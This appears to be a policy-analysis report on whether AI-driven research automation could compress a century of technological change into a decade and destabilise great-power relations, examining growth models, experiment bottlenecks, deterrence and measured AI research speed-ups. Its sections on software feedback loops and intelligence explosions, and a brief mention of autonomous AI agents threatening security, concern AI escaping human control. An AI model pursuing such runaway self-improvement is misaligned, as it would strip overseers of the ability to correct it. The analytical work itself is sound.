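# Whether AI could compress a century of technological change into a few years and destabilise the international order

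## The claim, its parts and the terms it uses

The pace of technological progress depends a good deal on how many skilled people work on it, and that number grows slowly. Several researchers expect artificial intelligence (AI) to remove this limit. They argue that once AI systems can do scientific and engineering research themselves, the supply of researchers could multiply many times over within a few years, and a century's worth of new technology might arrive in a decade or less. Some of them also argue that states would gain at different rates, and that the upheaval could end in a great war, one country dominating the world, or the collapse of the rules by which states deal with one another.

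Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Definitions of AGI vary. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) sets the threshold at the level of the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), each contributor chose their own definition. The political scientist James Fearon includes computers already in use, while Karl Mueller of the research organisation RAND reserves the term for AI that can also improve itself. The argument about technology requires AI that can do researchers' work, such as designing excellent catalysts, even if it cannot do physical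 tasks such as folding a shirt.

Laid out step by step, the argument has five premises:

1. AI can replace most of the human labour in research, and so speed up technology tenfold or more.
2. Inventions soon become military and economic power.
3. States gain unevenly, and the gaps between them last long enough to matter.
4. Large, fast shifts in power raise the risk of war, or allow one state to dominate the others.
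5. Nuclear deterrence, treaties and institutions do not adapt in time to contain the danger.

A chain of premises like this is weaker than it seems. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, granted the ones before it, should give the whole only about 33%. The prediction would then be more likely wrong than right, but that would still be an alarming chance of a world war.

On the other hand, the danger could remain even if one step in the argument fails. Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's technology, so a government could start a war over a breakthrough that was never going to come. Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, focuses on a long period before AGI in which no state can tell how far its rivals have got. She thinks a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, another contributor, thinks nearly the opposite, because he already sees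 companies cutting corners on safety to keep up. So even people who worry about the AI race disagree about whether speed is what makes it dangerous.

### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate such an acceleration with a thought experiment. They imagine that everything people invented, discovered or thought up between 1925 and 2025 had arrived in the ten years after 1925. Whatever really happened *n* years after the start of 1925 would then have happened *n*/10 years after it.

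The first nonstop flight across the Pacific then comes in late 1925. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later, in early 1927. Astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. Over any four years of the 1930s, the number of transistors on a chip grows a millionfold. Political events speed up by the same factor. About seven months pass between the outbreak of the Second World War and the atom bomb. As the European empires dissolve, thirty new states write constitutions within a year. The United Nations, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union all appear in under eight months, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours.

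Taken literally, this version would change nothing. If every process ran ten times faster, including thought and conversation, the same events would happen in the same order and nobody would notice. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer a second version, in which technology keeps its accelerated pace but people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day, a tenth of a normal waking day. The argument depends on this second version, because the problem arises when machines speed up but people, elections and negotiations do not.

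In the third version, everything one would expect by 2125 if progress continued at the past century's rate arrives within ten years. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such a decade is more likely than not if developers keep scaling up AI without a collective agreement to slow down, and they add that a century in a decade may be an understatement. Their forecast rests on a growth model, which has to be judged separately. The history of the 1920s is not evidence for the forecast, and they do not present it as evidence. They worry that human decisions would struggle to keep up with the fast decade, but they do not say it would be worse than a slow century.

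MacAskill and Moorhouse use "a century of technological progress" very broadly, to cover scientific breakthroughs and other intellectual advances as well as machines. Their list of developments from the last hundred years includes jet aircraft, oral contraceptives, decolonisation and existentialism. They also mean an average across fields, so on their account a century's worth of progress could occur with none at all in medicine or high-energy physics, as long as mathematics, computer science and the fields that rely on simulation advanced fast enough.

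The century of progress is an average across fields, which is a serious qualification for anyone thinking about war. If mathematics advanced by two hundred years and shipbuilding by five, the average would still be about a century, but navies would have much less to fear than the picture of biplanes giving way to stealth bombers suggests. They would still face some risk, since advances in mathematics might break the codes that protect their orders. Even if research in general sped up this much, it would take a separate argument to show that the particular technologies that shift power between states would too.

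This report distinguishes three kinds of acceleration. An intelligence explosion is very fast improvement in AI, driven by AI systems' work on AI. A technology explosion is a large, sustained rise in the overall rate of technological progress. An industrial explosion is very fast growth in physical production, once robots and AI can build more factories and robots with little human labour. A state could in principle have an intelligence explosion and be slow to get the other two. For example, it might have excellent software and many designs for missile interceptors, but only one factory able to make them.

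### From a blog post to a policy paper

The prediction of very rapid change is older than the current AI boom. The AI researcher Paul Christiano made it in a blog post of 23 August 2014, Christiano (2014), *Three impacts of machine intelligence*. He gave human-level AI a better than one-in-five chance of arriving in his lifetime, and forecast that it would bring four-year periods with more change than the previous 200 years. That is a compression of fifty to one, compared with ten to one for a century in a decade. The other two impacts he listed were a steep fall in human wages and a future no longer shaped by human values alone. He did not include war between states, and he expected faster growth and falling wages to be good for human welfare on balance.

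The political side of the idea was a recognised subject by July 2020. *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), a long interview published that month with a researcher then working on AI governance at Oxford, treats political instability as one of AI's long-run implications. It covers the subject under its own heading, separately from the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend.

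Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, then gave the claim its most combative form in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He asks readers to imagine the military technology of the twentieth century developing in less than ten years. Armies would go from horses, rifles and trenches to tanks within a couple of years, to supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles a couple of years after that, and then to stealth aircraft and precision weapons. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as great an advantage as the 20 to 30 years of technology that separated the American-led coalition from Iraq in the Gulf War. He chiefly fears domination by an authoritarian state, so he argues that the United States and its allies must develop superintelligence first. He concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or the frictions that might slow progress, but he barely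 softens his conclusion that older militaries would be hopelessly outclassed within years.

A year later, MacAskill and Moorhouse include war and domination in a much longer list of problems that would all come at once. They name two routes to war long discussed in international relations. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make its rivals less safe. Their example is an effective missile shield, which would let its owner strike first without fear of retaliation. In "Thucydides' Trap", a leading power that expects a challenger to overtake it soon feels pressure to fight while it is still ahead.

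In *AI and International Security*, a February 2026 paper for the AI developer OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues ask the reader to suppose that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made a hundred years of ordinary progress. The last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines, which are to carry nuclear missiles and survive by hiding, would not yet have been deployed. The science of finding it would already be fifty years beyond the level expected at the end of its service life. They conclude that nobody has the structures, culture or experience for "a century of military science occurring every decade".

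The submarine example is an illustration, and its tenfold figure is an assumption. Pruet and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that there are very few measurements of AI's effect on science and no sound way to project them forward. Many of the people they interviewed were more worried about whether armed forces could absorb the technology at all. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, compared an unready military to a guest at a feast with a jaw wired shut. If he is right, the weakest premise is that inventions soon become power, and a tenfold acceleration in the laboratory might speed up change in the fleet by much less.

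The claim gained some support over these twelve years, since AI improved enormously and a forecast that sounded eccentric in 2014 no longer does. But the five statements of it should not be counted as five separate findings, because they repeat one idea and the later writers knew the earlier work. The OpenAI paper, for example, discusses Aschenbrenner's essays by name.

### What "destabilise" can mean

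The international order is the distribution of power among states, together with the rules, treaties and institutions that govern their relations. The balance of power is the distribution alone, meaning how much military and economic strength each state has. The claim that AI could destabilise the order may mean that it could cause war between great powers, let one state dominate, or destroy the rules. Writers switch between these meanings, and people who seem to disagree about AI are sometimes discussing different outcomes.

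In security studies, instability usually means war between great powers. Mueller defines it as hostilities between countries that would not otherwise occur. Such hostilities have mostly been prevented by deterrence, which means persuading a rival not to attack, either by making the attack look likely to fail or by threatening a punishment that outweighs the gain. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) describes how this worked in the Cold War, when a superpower that attacked the other could expect to be destroyed in reply. This threat depends on having enough weapons that would survive an attack. A state has a secure second strike if it could still retaliate with nuclear weapons after any first attack. Navies take great care to hide missile submarines in order to preserve this ability. Strategists use the term strategic stability for a situation in which no nuclear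 power sees a gain in striking first.

The failure of deterrence that matters most here is preventive war, which a state begins to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. An example would be bombing data centres because they may yield better missiles in five years. A pre-emptive attack responds to a strike that the attacker thinks is imminent, as when a government bombs missiles that it believes will be launched tomorrow. Mueller notes that pre-emptive war may be lawful, while preventive war usually is not.

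Much writing on AI blurs pre-emptive and preventive war. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney warns of "pre-emptive war" in the years before one state builds superintelligence, though in the stricter usage this would mostly be preventive war. His warning is based on the theory of commitment problems. A state cannot bind itself not to use its future strength, so a rival may refuse a bargain today that both would prefer to fighting.

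Domination is a different outcome, and it need not involve fighting. It is usually called decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the phrase in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, according to *Counter considerations on AI arms races*. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe one peaceful route, in which a country with a brief technological lead claims the energy and minerals of the solar system before anyone else can reach them. It then dwarfs its rivals, perhaps without making them any poorer.

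A technological lead does not automatically bring domination. The United States briefly had the only nuclear weapons in the world and did not use them to conquer it. The interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* attributes this to ethical, political and normative constraints. The case is encouraging, but one democracy's restraint in the 1940s is weak evidence of how every possible leader would behave.

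The rules can also fail while the great powers stay at peace and roughly equal in power. In Kreps and colleagues, the editors note that AGI might upset economies and institutions without leading to direct conflict between states. Fearon describes two ways the rules could fail under these conditions. AI might put biological and chemical weapons within reach of small groups faster than any non-proliferation agreement could follow. It might also make propaganda so effective that governments lose the public trust they need to act together.

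War can occur without one country dominating the world or international institutions collapsing. American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953, but neither country came to dominate the world, and the United Nations survived.

Preventing instability in one of these senses can also make it more likely in another. Aschenbrenner wants a wide American lead because he fears domination by China. To the Chinese government, the same lead looks like domination by America, and a government that expects to lose its independence has a reason to attack before the gap widens. A single state in firm control might end great-power war altogether, but most of the world would hardly call that a success. Anyone who proposes to "keep things stable" has to specify which disaster they want to prevent and how much risk of the others they would accept.

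Fearon argues that AGI will not change the basic fact of the nuclear age, which is that a country able to destroy an attacker's cities is too dangerous to invade. If he is right, conquest of one nuclear power by another will remain too dangerous to attempt, however fast technology moves. His argument does not rule out destabilisation in the sense of a failure of rules and public trust, and he does not claim that it does. He expects AI to make terrorism and subversion worse.

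### How this differs from the fear of AI weapons

People often use the same name for a narrower worry. Drones that choose their own targets, cyberattacks that AI plans and carries out, and warning systems that leave generals minutes to decide could each make war more likely, even if AI never makes a scientific discovery. The claim about a compressed century concerns the general rate of invention, and the most important inventions might contain no AI.

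Pruet and colleagues defend the wider focus by arguing that general-purpose advances and slow changes in economic strength have often moved the balance of power more than particular weapons did. Clockmakers developed the marine chronometer for merchant shipping, but it also let European navies reach countries that had been safe from them. Steamships and quinine allowed European armies to move deep into other continents. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly argue that most of the Industrial Revolution's problems had little to do with steam engines themselves.

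The security analysts Jim Mitre and Joel Predd, whom Fearon discusses in Kreps and colleagues, also separate sudden "wonder weapons" from a systemic shift in the balance of global power in their list of five national security problems from AGI. The other three are non-experts who can build weapons of mass destruction, artificial agents that threaten security on their own account, and strategic instability. Fearon does not think either wonder weapons or a shift in global power is likely enough to justify an all-out race or an attack. He would give more attention to the non-experts and, to some extent, to strategic instability, and he offers no considered view on the artificial agents. The argument about a compressed century could hold without such agents, because states whose AI systems obeyed them perfectly would still be rivals.

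The hunt for submarines can raise both the narrow worry, about AI in military systems, and the wide one, about technologies that AI helps to discover. Engineers are using AI to pick out a submarine's faint magnetic trace from background noise, which makes AI part of a military sensor. Other researchers are using it to look for materials that superconduct at higher temperatures. Such a material would make very sensitive magnetic detectors practical at sea, and those detectors could contain no AI. The researchers looking for it may well be trying to build a better power cable, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover their work.

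## Whether automated research could speed up technology tenfold

The argument starts from the claim that if AI can do researchers' work, technology will advance at least ten times as fast as it does now. MacAskill and Moorhouse support this with a short economic model, set out mostly in the notes to their paper. The model is simple enough to check by hand, and its result depends almost entirely on a few assumptions.

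### How the model turns researchers into technology

Economists call an equation that links research to technological progress an idea production function. MacAskill and Moorhouse take theirs from semi-endogenous growth theory, a branch of economics in which progress continues only as long as the number of researchers keeps growing:

growth rate of A = α × S^λ ÷ A^β

A is the level of technology, and S is research effort, the total thinking work that goes into research. The constant α sets the scale, and λ and β describe two kinds of diminishing returns.

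The exponent λ accounts for duplicated research. Researchers who work at the same time often pursue the same result, so doubling their number less than doubles what they find. Economists call this "stepping on toes". MacAskill and Moorhouse set λ at 0.75, which means that a hundred times as many researchers produce about 32 times as much.

The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as technology advances. This effect is called "fishing out", because people find the easy ideas first. With β at 2.4, each doubling of the technology level cuts the growth that a given research force can produce to about a fifth. These values of β and λ come from the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, who studied the period from 1930 to 2015. They assumed a value for λ and estimated β to fit it. With λ at 1, their estimate of β is 3.1.

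If research effort grows by 4% a year, roughly its historical rate, technological growth in the equation settles at 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4, or 1.25% a year. At that pace the technology level rises about 3.5-fold in a hundred years, which is what "a century of progress" means in the model.

### Where the 600-fold figure comes from

MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that research effort would have to rise at least 600-fold in ten years to produce a century of progress. They get there in two steps. To make technology advance ten times faster on the first day, S^0.75 has to rise tenfold, so S has to rise about 21.5-fold. From then on ideas also get harder to find ten times faster than usual. To hold the pace, research effort has to grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, and ten years of that multiplies it by 29. Multiplying 21.5 by 29 gives about 620. (The formula printed in the note has the growth rate of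 technology where the growth rate of research effort belongs, but the result is the one they intended.)

The figure is somewhat low. Research effort growing at 4% a year multiplies by 50 over a century, so fitting a full century of progress into the decade takes a 50-fold rise after the initial jump, not a 29-fold one. That brings the total increase to about 1,100-fold. The calculation also assumes that research effort jumps 21-fold at once. If it grows at a constant rate instead, most of the added effort comes late in the decade, and the required rise is about 2,600-fold, or 120% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the constant rate at around 100% a year, which by the same equation gives about 80 years of progress.

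The answer depends heavily on λ:

| λ | Sudden jump, then 40% growth a year | Constant growth for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 290-fold | 850-fold |
| 0.75 | 620-fold | 2,600-fold |
| 0.5 | 2,900-fold | 25,000-fold |
| 0.25 | 290,000-fold | 30 million-fold |

MacAskill and Moorhouse cite evidence that λ is above 0.5, and an argument that it would be closer to 1 for AI. The argument is that part of the apparent duplication among human researchers may come from a decline in average ability as the profession grows, whereas extra copies of an AI system would be as able as the first.

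β does not appear in the table because it has no effect on the answer. Fishing out slows the ordinary century exactly as much as it slows the compressed one, so it cancels when the two are compared. The objection that ideas are getting harder to find is probably the most familiar one to this whole line of thought, and against this particular calculation it does nothing. It would matter if ideas became harder to find at a faster rate than they did in the twentieth century.

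### How fast AI research effort would grow

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in March 2025 that AI research effort was growing at least 25-fold a year. The cost of running a model of given ability was falling about tenfold a year and the computing power available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold, which together give the 25-fold figure. They describe this as 600 times faster than the growth of human research effort, because a 25-fold rise is an increase of 2,400% and human research effort grows 4% a year. This figure is unrelated to the 600-fold requirement. The gap is smaller if the comparison allows for compounding, but human research effort growing at 4% a year would still take 82 years to grow 25-fold.

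MacAskill and Moorhouse's decade starts when AI contributes as much to research as all human researchers do, which they thought likely to happen within two decades. In their conservative case, developers can no longer increase the computing power they use to train models, but the software still becomes 2.5 times more efficient each year and the computing power for running it doubles. AI research effort then grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade. The paper's closing discussion gives the figure as ten billion, but its table and its growth rate both give ten million. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that this growth would produce more than 300 years of progress. Solving their equation in continuous time gives about 280 years. In their aggressive case, research effort grows 25-fold a year, or about a hundred trillion-fold in a decade.

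The conservative case gives several thousand times the growth in research effort that the model requires. Even if the yearly doublings came half as often, research effort would grow about 3,200-fold, still just enough to meet that requirement.

The conservative case is less cautious than its name suggests, though. It assumes that software efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year with no growth in training compute. Their forecast for the coming decade without a feedback loop has efficiency improving only twofold a year, even though training compute is still growing. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that software and computing power grew together in the past, so some gains credited to better software may have depended on larger machines. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives large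 gains at high levels of training compute but fairly small ones at low levels. If efficiency stalled when training compute did, only the yearly doubling of computing power for running models would remain. Research effort would then grow a thousandfold over the decade and produce about 80 years of progress, which would still be extraordinary but would remove the huge safety margin.

By late 2026 the software trends were at least as fast as those in the model. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, use estimates that training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, a sixfold gain each year, whereas MacAskill and Moorhouse assumed a threefold gain. They also cite a March 2025 finding that the price of a given level of performance falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, though part of this comes from cheaper hardware. The length of task that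 AI systems can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024, compared with about every seven months before then.

Chan and colleagues also estimate how large an AI workforce would be. OpenAI alone can generate about ten trillion tokens a day, tokens being the fragments of words that language models read and write. On one set of AI research tasks, models used about half a million tokens on a job of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI's daily output would match the work of 20 million researchers. Allowing for error, they put the figure between 2 million and 200 million, compared with roughly ten million human researchers worldwide. The estimate assumes AI systems that are as good as human experts and need no more computing power to run than today's. If it is right, there is already enough computing power for an AI workforce as large as the human one, and the date depends on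 when the systems become good enough.

### The software feedback loop

The aggressive case, unlike the conservative one, requires AI to improve itself. In a software feedback loop, AI systems find better ways to train and run AI. This produces a larger or smarter AI workforce on the same chips, which then improves the methods again.

Most technologies help a little with their own improvement, but the effect usually dies out. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Xerox 914, a photocopier launched in 1959. It presumably helped Xerox's engineers design the next photocopier slightly faster, but it did not set off runaway progress in photocopiers. For AI to sustain a loop of self-improvement, each doubling of research effort has to at least double software performance, many times in a row. If the first AI researchers double the performance of their successors, but those successors manage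 only a 1.5-fold gain, progress speeds up briefly and then slows.

Chan and colleagues express the condition with the same kind of equation, where A is now the quality of AI software. Once AI does all the research, research effort is proportional to A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, which they write as *r* = λ/β > 1. The values MacAskill and Moorhouse use for technology in general give an *r* of about 0.3, so AI software would need an *r* more than three times as high for its progress to accelerate.

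In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill estimated *r* for three subfields of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. In two of the three, the 90% range also includes values well below 1. They also warn that the debate rests on shakier data than most people realise. For instance, they measure labour by counting published authors, which misses any help from neighbouring fields. Using the central values, Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would become ten times faster about 17 months after full automation.

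That calculation uses an average λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double their output. This is odd, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work, so doubling their number should less than double output. If λ is really 0.75 and *r* is unchanged, a tenfold speed-up takes about two and a half years. The loop still accelerates, but people have more time to notice it.

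Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives one of the more optimistic estimates. It estimates that after AI takes over AI research, efficiency could improve by a factor of a million to ten quadrillion (10^16) before reaching hard limits. This would amount to 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse are more cautious, giving roughly even odds that progress from software alone would accelerate.

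All of these figures assume full automation. While humans still do some of the work, they can delay the rest. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, list shortages of human labour, computing power and data as factors that could weaken the self-improvement loop. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that cannot easily substitute for one another, some of which only humans can do. In that model, better technology gets more research out of each chip and also shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. Only the second effect removes the human bottleneck, so a million cheap copies of a system that cannot choose a research direction may achieve little.

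When λ is larger than β, the standard equation has A reaching infinity on a definite date, which hardly anyone believes would literally happen. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this result comes from treating the loop as instantaneous. Each trip around the loop takes time, which he calls the generation time. If a doubling of AI speed takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if every trip takes at least, say, a week, only finitely many fit into any finite period, and A stays finite however much each trip adds.

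Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum time between generations of AI. Replacing the machines that print computer chips takes decades, and improving the main training run takes months. Rewriting the software around a finished model can take seconds, but the improvements available from that alone soon run out. Training runs can currently last three months or more. At four generations a year, the fivefold annual growth in the conservative case would require each generation to raise total research effort by about 50%, which is demanding but far from infinite.

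Ord expects a period of acceleration, then fast but steady exponential growth at machine speed, and finally a plateau. He also argues that no measurement over a limited range can show whether an intelligence explosion is coming, since high returns now may fall later. In a conversation that Wiblin (2026) recorded in July, Ord says that self-improvement probably won't set off such an explosion, though he still takes the possibility seriously. As he points out, none of this counts much against a tenfold speed-up. If AI research ran ten times faster, with no change in the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress in AI, along with many of the dangers.

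### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues against a stronger claim, that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans. Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, thinks that such an extraordinary claim requires extraordinary evidence and that its defenders have not supplied it.

Thorstad gives evidence of fishing out. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of eighteen. Thorstad adds that AI researchers would face the same decline, because the difficulty lies in the problems and not in whoever works on them. He is surely right about this, but MacAskill and Moorhouse's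 equation already includes fishing out, which cancels out of their result.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power, since exponential increases in computing have brought only linear gains in chess ratings and weather forecasting. The chess example is weak because chess ratings are logarithmic, and Ord notes that the same history looks exponential if one measures the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Still, MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that a tenfold gain in efficiency is equivalent to having ten times as many researchers, and Thorstad's doubts are a reason to want evidence for that assumption.

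His warning about extrapolation applies to them too. In 1960 a well-known model that fitted past population growth predicted an infinite world population by 2026. Growth slowed, and demographers now expect a peak of about 11 billion. This example seriously weakens forecasts that research effort will grow a hundred trillion-fold, but it is less damaging to a forecast of a few thousand-fold, which would be enough to fit a century of technological change into a decade.

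The objection about bottlenecks does carry over. Thorstad points out that if nine-tenths of a process can be made arbitrarily fast but the remaining tenth cannot be sped up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster, which is the speed-up in dispute. If a fifth of the work cannot be sped up, the limit is five times.

### What happens when experiments do not speed up

A computer can propose a thousand new catalysts in an afternoon, but someone still has to make and test them. Metal takes time to fatigue, and drug trials have to wait for results in patients. The basic model leaves out this physical work and waiting because research effort in it consists only of thinking.

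Economists can put experiments back with a constant-elasticity function. Let T be the amount of thinking and E the number of experiments, with both equal to 1 today, and give them equal shares:

progress = (½ × T^ρ + ½ × E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The elasticity of substitution, equal to 1 ÷ (1 − ρ), measures how easily researchers can replace one input with the other. At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1, and progress equals 2 ÷ (1/T + 1/E), where T is thinking and E is experiments, both relative to today's level. If experiments stay at today's level while thinking grows without limit, 1/T approaches zero and progress approaches 2, so even a trillion AI geniuses could at most double the pace of research.

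At an elasticity of 0.8, the same calculation gives a limit of 16, so a tenfold speed-up is possible, but only with about 4,100 times as much thinking. Below about 0.77, no amount of thinking makes progress ten times faster while experiments stay fixed. At 1 or above, there is no limit. Whether the argument's first premise can be true therefore depends on a modest difference in a number that is very hard to measure.

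The limit is tighter if the formula describes research effort instead of the speed of progress. In the idea production function, duplicated work and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas then reduce what a 16-fold rise in effort achieves. Over ten years, that rise yields about 41 years of progress.

MacAskill and Moorhouse do allow for physical inputs. They give thinking a weight of 70%, based on labour's share of research spending, and conclude that research effort would have to grow about 10,000-fold instead of 1,000-fold. But with constant growth and no increase in physical inputs, their formula requires it to grow about 74,000-fold. The conservative case would still easily exceed this and produce some 170 years of progress.

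But their formula, known as Cobb-Douglas, has an elasticity of exactly 1, which means it assumes the point in dispute, that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of laboratories. The allowance therefore measures the effect of a mild bottleneck, but not of a severe one.

In one note, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a world in which AI researchers do the easily divided work first, until almost all the remaining work has to wait for experiments that must be run one after another. Progress then rises with the logarithm of research effort, so a 10 million-fold increase in effort makes technology advance about 13 times faster, even if ideas don't get harder to find. They concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear under these conditions. Technology also reaches the 13-fold pace only at the end of the decade, and the average speed-up over the ten years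 is about sevenfold.

Most evidence about the elasticity comes from AI research, where the experiments run on computers. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. In its basic model, thinking and computing power are substitutes, with an elasticity above 1. In a second model, where useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI systems, they are complements, with an elasticity below 1. The conclusion from these data therefore depends on whether researchers can learn from small experiments what will work in large systems.

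Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, works through the same formula with ρ at −0.2, an elasticity of about 0.83, and finds a limit of roughly 30-fold. A commenter on Davidson's post objects to any low limit, arguing that a company with OpenAI's computers but staff who thought ten times more slowly than humans would surely make much slower progress. The commenter thinks it would be a strange coincidence if faster thinking stopped helping just at the human level. The commenter adds that computing power for experiments has grown about a hundred million-fold in 13 years, and labour far less, without labour becoming a hard limit. Davidson accepts much of this, but replies that the number of experiments close to the size of the largest systems has barely grown, so the history does not rule out a bottleneck in experiments of that size.

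The example of the aliens is a good argument against a twofold limit on the speed-up. It is less useful for deciding between eightfold and eightyfold, and it doesn't help settle the question for fields whose experiments use wind tunnels or living animals.

One of MacAskill and Moorhouse's four replies to the general objection is that researchers can often simulate an experiment or reuse old data. They estimate that experimenters would have needed 80 years to do what DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, did in a year. Yet AlphaFold does not fully explain how proteins behave, and experiments still give more detailed information that matters for drugs. Simulation works best where scientists know the rules well enough to program them or have enough data to learn them, but at the frontier of research they often have neither.

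They also expect AI to choose experiments far better. If physical tests are scarce, it becomes worthwhile to devote the equivalent of millions of years of thought to designing each one and analysing the results. This is plausible, and many laboratories do waste experiments. But the elasticity measures how readily thought can replace experiments, so the reply amounts to a prediction that the elasticity is high. An estimate from chemistry or engineering would strengthen that prediction.

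A better argument is that the number of experiments would grow. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect governments and companies to move people into laboratories, run more tests in parallel and eventually use robots. In the constant-elasticity formula, the limit on the speed-up rises in proportion to the number of experiments. At an elasticity of 0.5, five times as many experiments raise the limit from twofold to tenfold. At 0.8, two-thirds more experiments raise it from 16-fold to about 27-fold. A tenfold speed-up is therefore much more believable if laboratories can expand severalfold within a few years. That expansion depends on buildings and machines, and it would help little with tests that have to be run one after another.

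Their remaining reply is that progress is an average, so slow fields cannot hold back the total. This is true by definition. They admit in a note that the average is not straightforward because a field that becomes very productive can shrink as a share of the economy and so count for less.

Together, the replies make a large acceleration likely once AI can do most research, but they justify less confidence in a tenfold speed-up across technology as a whole. Most of the enormous growth in AI research effort, which makes the forecast look safe, is useless if a limit exists. A three- to tenfold speed-up that varies between fields fits the evidence at least as well as a full century of progress in a decade.

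### Whether the fast fields are the ones that matter to armies

An average tenfold speed-up could hide large differences between fields. Suppose technology consisted of ten equally important fields, three of which ran 30 times faster while the other seven ran 1.5 times faster. The average speed-up would be just over ten, which amounts to a century of progress in a decade, but seven of the ten fields would have advanced by only fifteen years.

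MacAskill and Moorhouse give no separate figures for military research, but they expect fields with slow or expensive experiments to speed up least. This suggests that work on codebreaking, cyberattack and drone flight software would speed up more than work on jet engines, torpedoes and submarine hulls. Researchers can test most ideas in the first group on a computer, while engineers have to build, test and rebuild the hardware in the second.

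Many weapons fall between the two. In the submarine example, AI could quickly get better at picking out a faint signal from recordings a navy already has. But the navy would have to test new detectors at sea, in different waters and seasons, before relying on them. Tenfold progress is therefore a much easier assumption to defend for analysing recordings than for developing detectors.

Progress can also be dangerous if it speeds up attack more than defence. Chan and colleagues think attack and defence in cyberspace might speed up together, since both are largely digital. In biology, defence might lag behind. AI could help design viruses and vaccines equally quickly, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient.

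A speed-up of much less than tenfold in military technology would also be enough to cause trouble. If a military field advanced only two or three times faster than usual, it would make 20 to 30 years of progress in a decade, which is the gap Aschenbrenner puts between the two sides in the Gulf War. Equipment bought at the start of the decade would be as outdated by the end as Iraq's was.

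## How much AI has sped up research so far

AI already does part of the work of research, and by late 2026 some of its contribution could be measured. There is no general index of technological progress, and the available figures count tasks AI has completed, papers, software flaws and solved problems. Most of these figures come from AI companies or from fields where a computer can check the answer.

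### Inside the AI companies

The most detailed company account is OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on 18 November. It covers coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs with little supervision. OpenAI estimated how long each task would have taken a person and how often the agent finished it without help. For tasks of two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Success also varied by type of work, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models.

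These rates depend on which tasks researchers delegate, and OpenAI warns that this may have changed between March and October. The same agent will succeed more often if researchers learn what it does well and give it only those tasks, and less often if they give it harder ones.

Most of OpenAI's other figures measure effort. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents were working 3.1 days for every day of human research labour. The median researcher's use of agents, valued at list prices, rose from about $600 a day then to $2,400 in October. That fits the monthly doubling Emberson found in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, but a fourfold rise in use doesn't make research four times faster. Researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since January 2025, though they had far more computing power.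 More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little high-level planning.

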